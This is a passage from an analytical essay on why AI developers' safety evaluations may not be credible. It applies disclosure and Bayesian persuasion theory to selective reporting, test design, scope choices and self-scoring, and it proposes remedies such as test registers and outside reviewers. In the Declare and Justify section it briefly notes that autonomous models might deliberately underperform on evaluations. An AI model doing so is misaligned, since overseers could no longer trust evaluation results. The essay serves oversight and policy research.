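That can harm an honest developer. Suppose readers see a single pass and think it equally likely that the developer ran one test or five. Their credence should be 0.69. If the developer ran only one test, 0.82 would be justified, but the developer has no way to prove that it ran only one. A public register of tests would therefore benefit honest developers, because it would let them show that they had left no tests out.

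Registering one test may not be enough to make results credible, however. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to one public test and can then run more tests in private and reveal only the helpful ones. If readers know the maximum number of extra tests, the sender can prove that it has hidden nothing by running that many and publishing them all, even if the extra tests are meaningless. Selective disclosure becomes a problem when readers are sufficiently unsure of the maximum. An AI developer could reduce that doubt by letting an evaluator check a complete log of its evaluation runs.

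How much readers should worry about hidden tests also depends on how likely they think it is, after the public test, that the model is safe. In the main example that Dai and colleagues use, the reader has three choices and switches to one the sender prefers when the probability of the good state reaches one third, and again at two thirds. Suppose customers choose in this way between rejecting a model, restricting it and using it freely. If the public test leaves them at a probability of one half, the developer has a strong incentive to run another test in secret, because a good result would persuade them to use the model freely and nobody would hear about a bad one. At three quarters, they would already use it freely. By this standard, the pass that puts the probability at 0.82 would not invite suspicion about hidden tests, but the pass with the looser mark, which puts it at 0.64, would.

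A legal duty to publish helps only if companies obey it. Dai and colleagues cite a study that found that only 40.9% of clinical trials required to report their results in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

Readers may also be less suspicious than these theories assume. In a laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that people disclosed favourable private information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the people they played with were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety reports get very little such feedback. If a developer leaves out a worrying result and no catastrophe follows, readers never learn that they misjudged the silence.

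Even readers who know how much evidence exists may not have time to read it all. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few observations, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. When a full risk report runs to 186 pages, readers of the launch announcement can sensibly assume the same about the results it leaves out.

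### What a designer gains when it publishes everything

Whoever designs a test keeps an advantage even when the full results are published. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses how to investigate, but must report the full outcome honestly.

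If 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, a perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60.

The judge knows how the investigation works and reasons correctly, but only the prosecutor benefits from it. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. Following the investigation is also right in 70, because the judge convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones.

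An AI developer could design a safety test in a similar way. Suppose customers initially think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and will use it only if the test result makes it at least 80% likely to be safe. The test that gets the most models accepted would pass every safe model and a quarter of the dangerous ones. Customers would then accept 62.5% of models, compared with 50% under a perfect test. One in five accepted models would be dangerous, even if the developer published every result.

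No developer can tune a test that precisely, because nobody knows the error rates of a frontier evaluation well enough. This limits what a developer can gain from deliberate design, but it also makes the results harder for readers to interpret. Unlike the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, who knows how often the investigation accuses innocent people, a reader of a system card usually doesn't know how often a dangerous model would pass.

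Their theory also suggests why developers test more carefully when somebody demands it. Persuasion helps a developer only if the audience would otherwise refuse. If customers will use a new model whether or not anyone has tested it, an informative test gains the developer no sales and may lose it something.

### Design with evidence

A developer that both writes the tests and controls the results can make a pass almost uninformative without loosening the pass mark. It can vary the prompts, tools or computing budget, run the test again, and publish a favourable version. The reader's credence after a pass should be 0.60 if the developer tried five versions, 0.53 if it tried ten, and 0.50 if it tried twenty. Twenty runs would be a small number for an automated benchmark. Staff who keep adjusting a test until it "works" can produce the same selection without intending to mislead anyone.

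Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 shows a milder form of the problem, since nobody has suggested that Anthropic ran several surveys and chose the best. But Anthropic wrote the questions and published only a summary, so the public could not spot the flaws that METR found in the private material.

Designing the tests and choosing which results to publish undermine credibility more than any other pair of powers, because a developer can write any number of tests and publish only the favorable results. These powers are also relatively easy to separate. The developer can keep designing its own tests if an outsider sees every result and can report how many there were.

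Powers over scope and evidence combine in much the same way. A developer that can leave a model out of the testing programme without disclosing the omission can keep whole models out of the published record, just as selective reporting keeps out single tests. In the earlier example, where the evaluator tests nine models and never hears about the tenth, the record looks as good as it would if the tenth had passed.

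### Evidence with scoring

A reader who sees only a verdict has to wonder whether the developer would have given the same one whatever the results were. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) analyses this kind of doubt. In one example, a firm decides how much to invest after reading a central bank's message. The bank may have followed its official procedure, or the country's leader may have dictated the message. Because the firm cannot tell which happened, even an honest report persuades it less.

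The same reasoning applies to a developer's verdict. In the earlier example, a safe model passes the test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20%. If there is a 30% chance that the developer's leaders would declare the model safe regardless of the result, a declaration of safety raises the probability that the model is safe only to 0.68. If the developer publishes the test result, readers can ignore the declaration, and a pass raises the probability to 0.82.

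Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a real example, though nobody has shown that its leaders ignored a result. The public version did not show how close the company's private estimate came to the threshold, so readers could not tell how much the verdict depended on judgement.

This pair of powers does more damage when a result is close to the threshold. When a model fails nearly every relevant task despite a serious effort to bring out its abilities, few competent judges would disagree about the verdict, and readers lose little by seeing only a summary. Near a threshold, the verdict depends almost entirely on judgement, and the developer is judging its own model. Frontier models have come closer to several thresholds in 2026, so holding both powers damages developers' credibility more than it did two years ago.

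### Scope with scoring

A developer with these two powers can declare that a test does not apply to a model after seeing the model's score, as xAI did when its coding model exceeded the company's limit on lying. If a company exempted every model that failed, all its models would comply with its framework, safe or not, and a statement that a model complies would leave the reader's probability that the model is safe at 0.50. If the company exempted half of the models that failed, the statement would raise that probability to 0.61.

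xAI did less harm than it could have, because it published the score and critics could apply the limit themselves. Scope with scoring is therefore less dangerous than either pair that includes evidence, as long as the developer has run the test and published the result.

The remedy also takes little effort, because a developer can write its exemptions into the framework before testing starts. If the developer later finds that a benchmark is a poor fit for a model, it can report both the failure and its reasons for discounting that failure.

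### Scope with design

Transparency helps least when a developer both chooses which risks to evaluate and designs the tests. The developer can choose a narrow set of risks, write sensible tests for them, publish every transcript and let outsiders judge the results, and still miss the main danger because it lies outside that set.

Suppose the tests cover the danger in only half of all dangerous models. A model with an untested danger passes as often as a safe one. One pass then raises the probability that a model is safe to 0.62, and five passes out of five raise it to 0.67. More passes cannot raise it further, because they rule out only the dangers that the tests cover. When the developer had no scope power, five published passes raised the probability to 0.999.

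Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what has to be true before a low score counts as evidence of safety. They name three assumptions about existing models:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- The proxy tasks are valid, meaning that a model which fails them could not do the dangerous task by some other route.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

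Whether the first assumption holds depends on how the developer uses its scope power, while the other two depend mostly on design. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions for misuse, because evaluators can work with experts who understand how attackers think. They see no clear way to do so for models that act on their own, which might cause harm in ways no human has considered or perform badly on purpose.

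They want regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the defence, and to stop development of high-risk systems when the defence is inadequate. They say this could stop a great deal of development, since many of the assumptions can't yet be justified. Requiring developers only to state their assumptions would restrict development far less, and would still change current practice, since eight of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined stated none.

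In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI chose both the attackers to consider and the method of testing. The favourable result may be sound for those attackers, but it is much weaker evidence about better-funded ones.

Leaving developers this pair of powers is also the main weakness of the American state laws, since a developer can comply fully with SB 53 and the RAISE Act while testing for the wrong danger. The European Code of Practice does more to limit the pair because it requires developers to assess four specified risks.

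### What a developer can keep

Of the powers a developer might keep, scoring its own results undermines credibility least. If the developer publishes the results in enough detail for others to reach their own verdict, readers need not rely much on the developer's. It should also set the threshold before it sees the results, since a threshold chosen afterwards may simply reflect the model's score. Where security prevents full publication, an outside body can stand in for the public if it sees the results and is free to publish a competing verdict. METR had roughly this role when it reviewed Anthropic's reports, though under some contracts Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

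A developer that keeps control of test design has to do somewhat more to stay credible, because of the advantage that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe. It would have to list its planned safety tests in advance and report every result. It should also report how often each test detects a dangerous ability in a model that has it, which is the figure readers need most and almost never get. The developer could measure this for some risks. For example, it could run a new hacking test on an older model that outsiders have already seen carry out a similar attack, and check whether the test detects the ability. Outsiders should also be able to add their own tests, as they already can when a developer gives them good access to the model.

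Developers can withhold much of their evidence from the public without losing credibility if they cannot hide that it exists. Readers can treat an unreported result as a warning only if they know the test took place, so the list of tests has to be public even if the transcripts are not. Someone outside the company must also see the full results and be able to say whether the withheld material affects the verdict. METR already does part of this in its statements about redactions. The arrangement works best when the results are clear, because when they are ambiguous, readers also have to trust the outsider's scientific judgement.

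Full control over the scope of testing undermines a developer's credibility more than any other power, because openness about the tests it ran cannot make up for the ones it left out. The problem is the freedom to drop tests, so a developer can keep the freedom to add them without losing credibility. If outsiders set a minimum list of tests that reduced the share of dangerous models with an untested danger from a half to a tenth, the highest probability of safety that passing every test could support would rise from 0.67 to 0.91.
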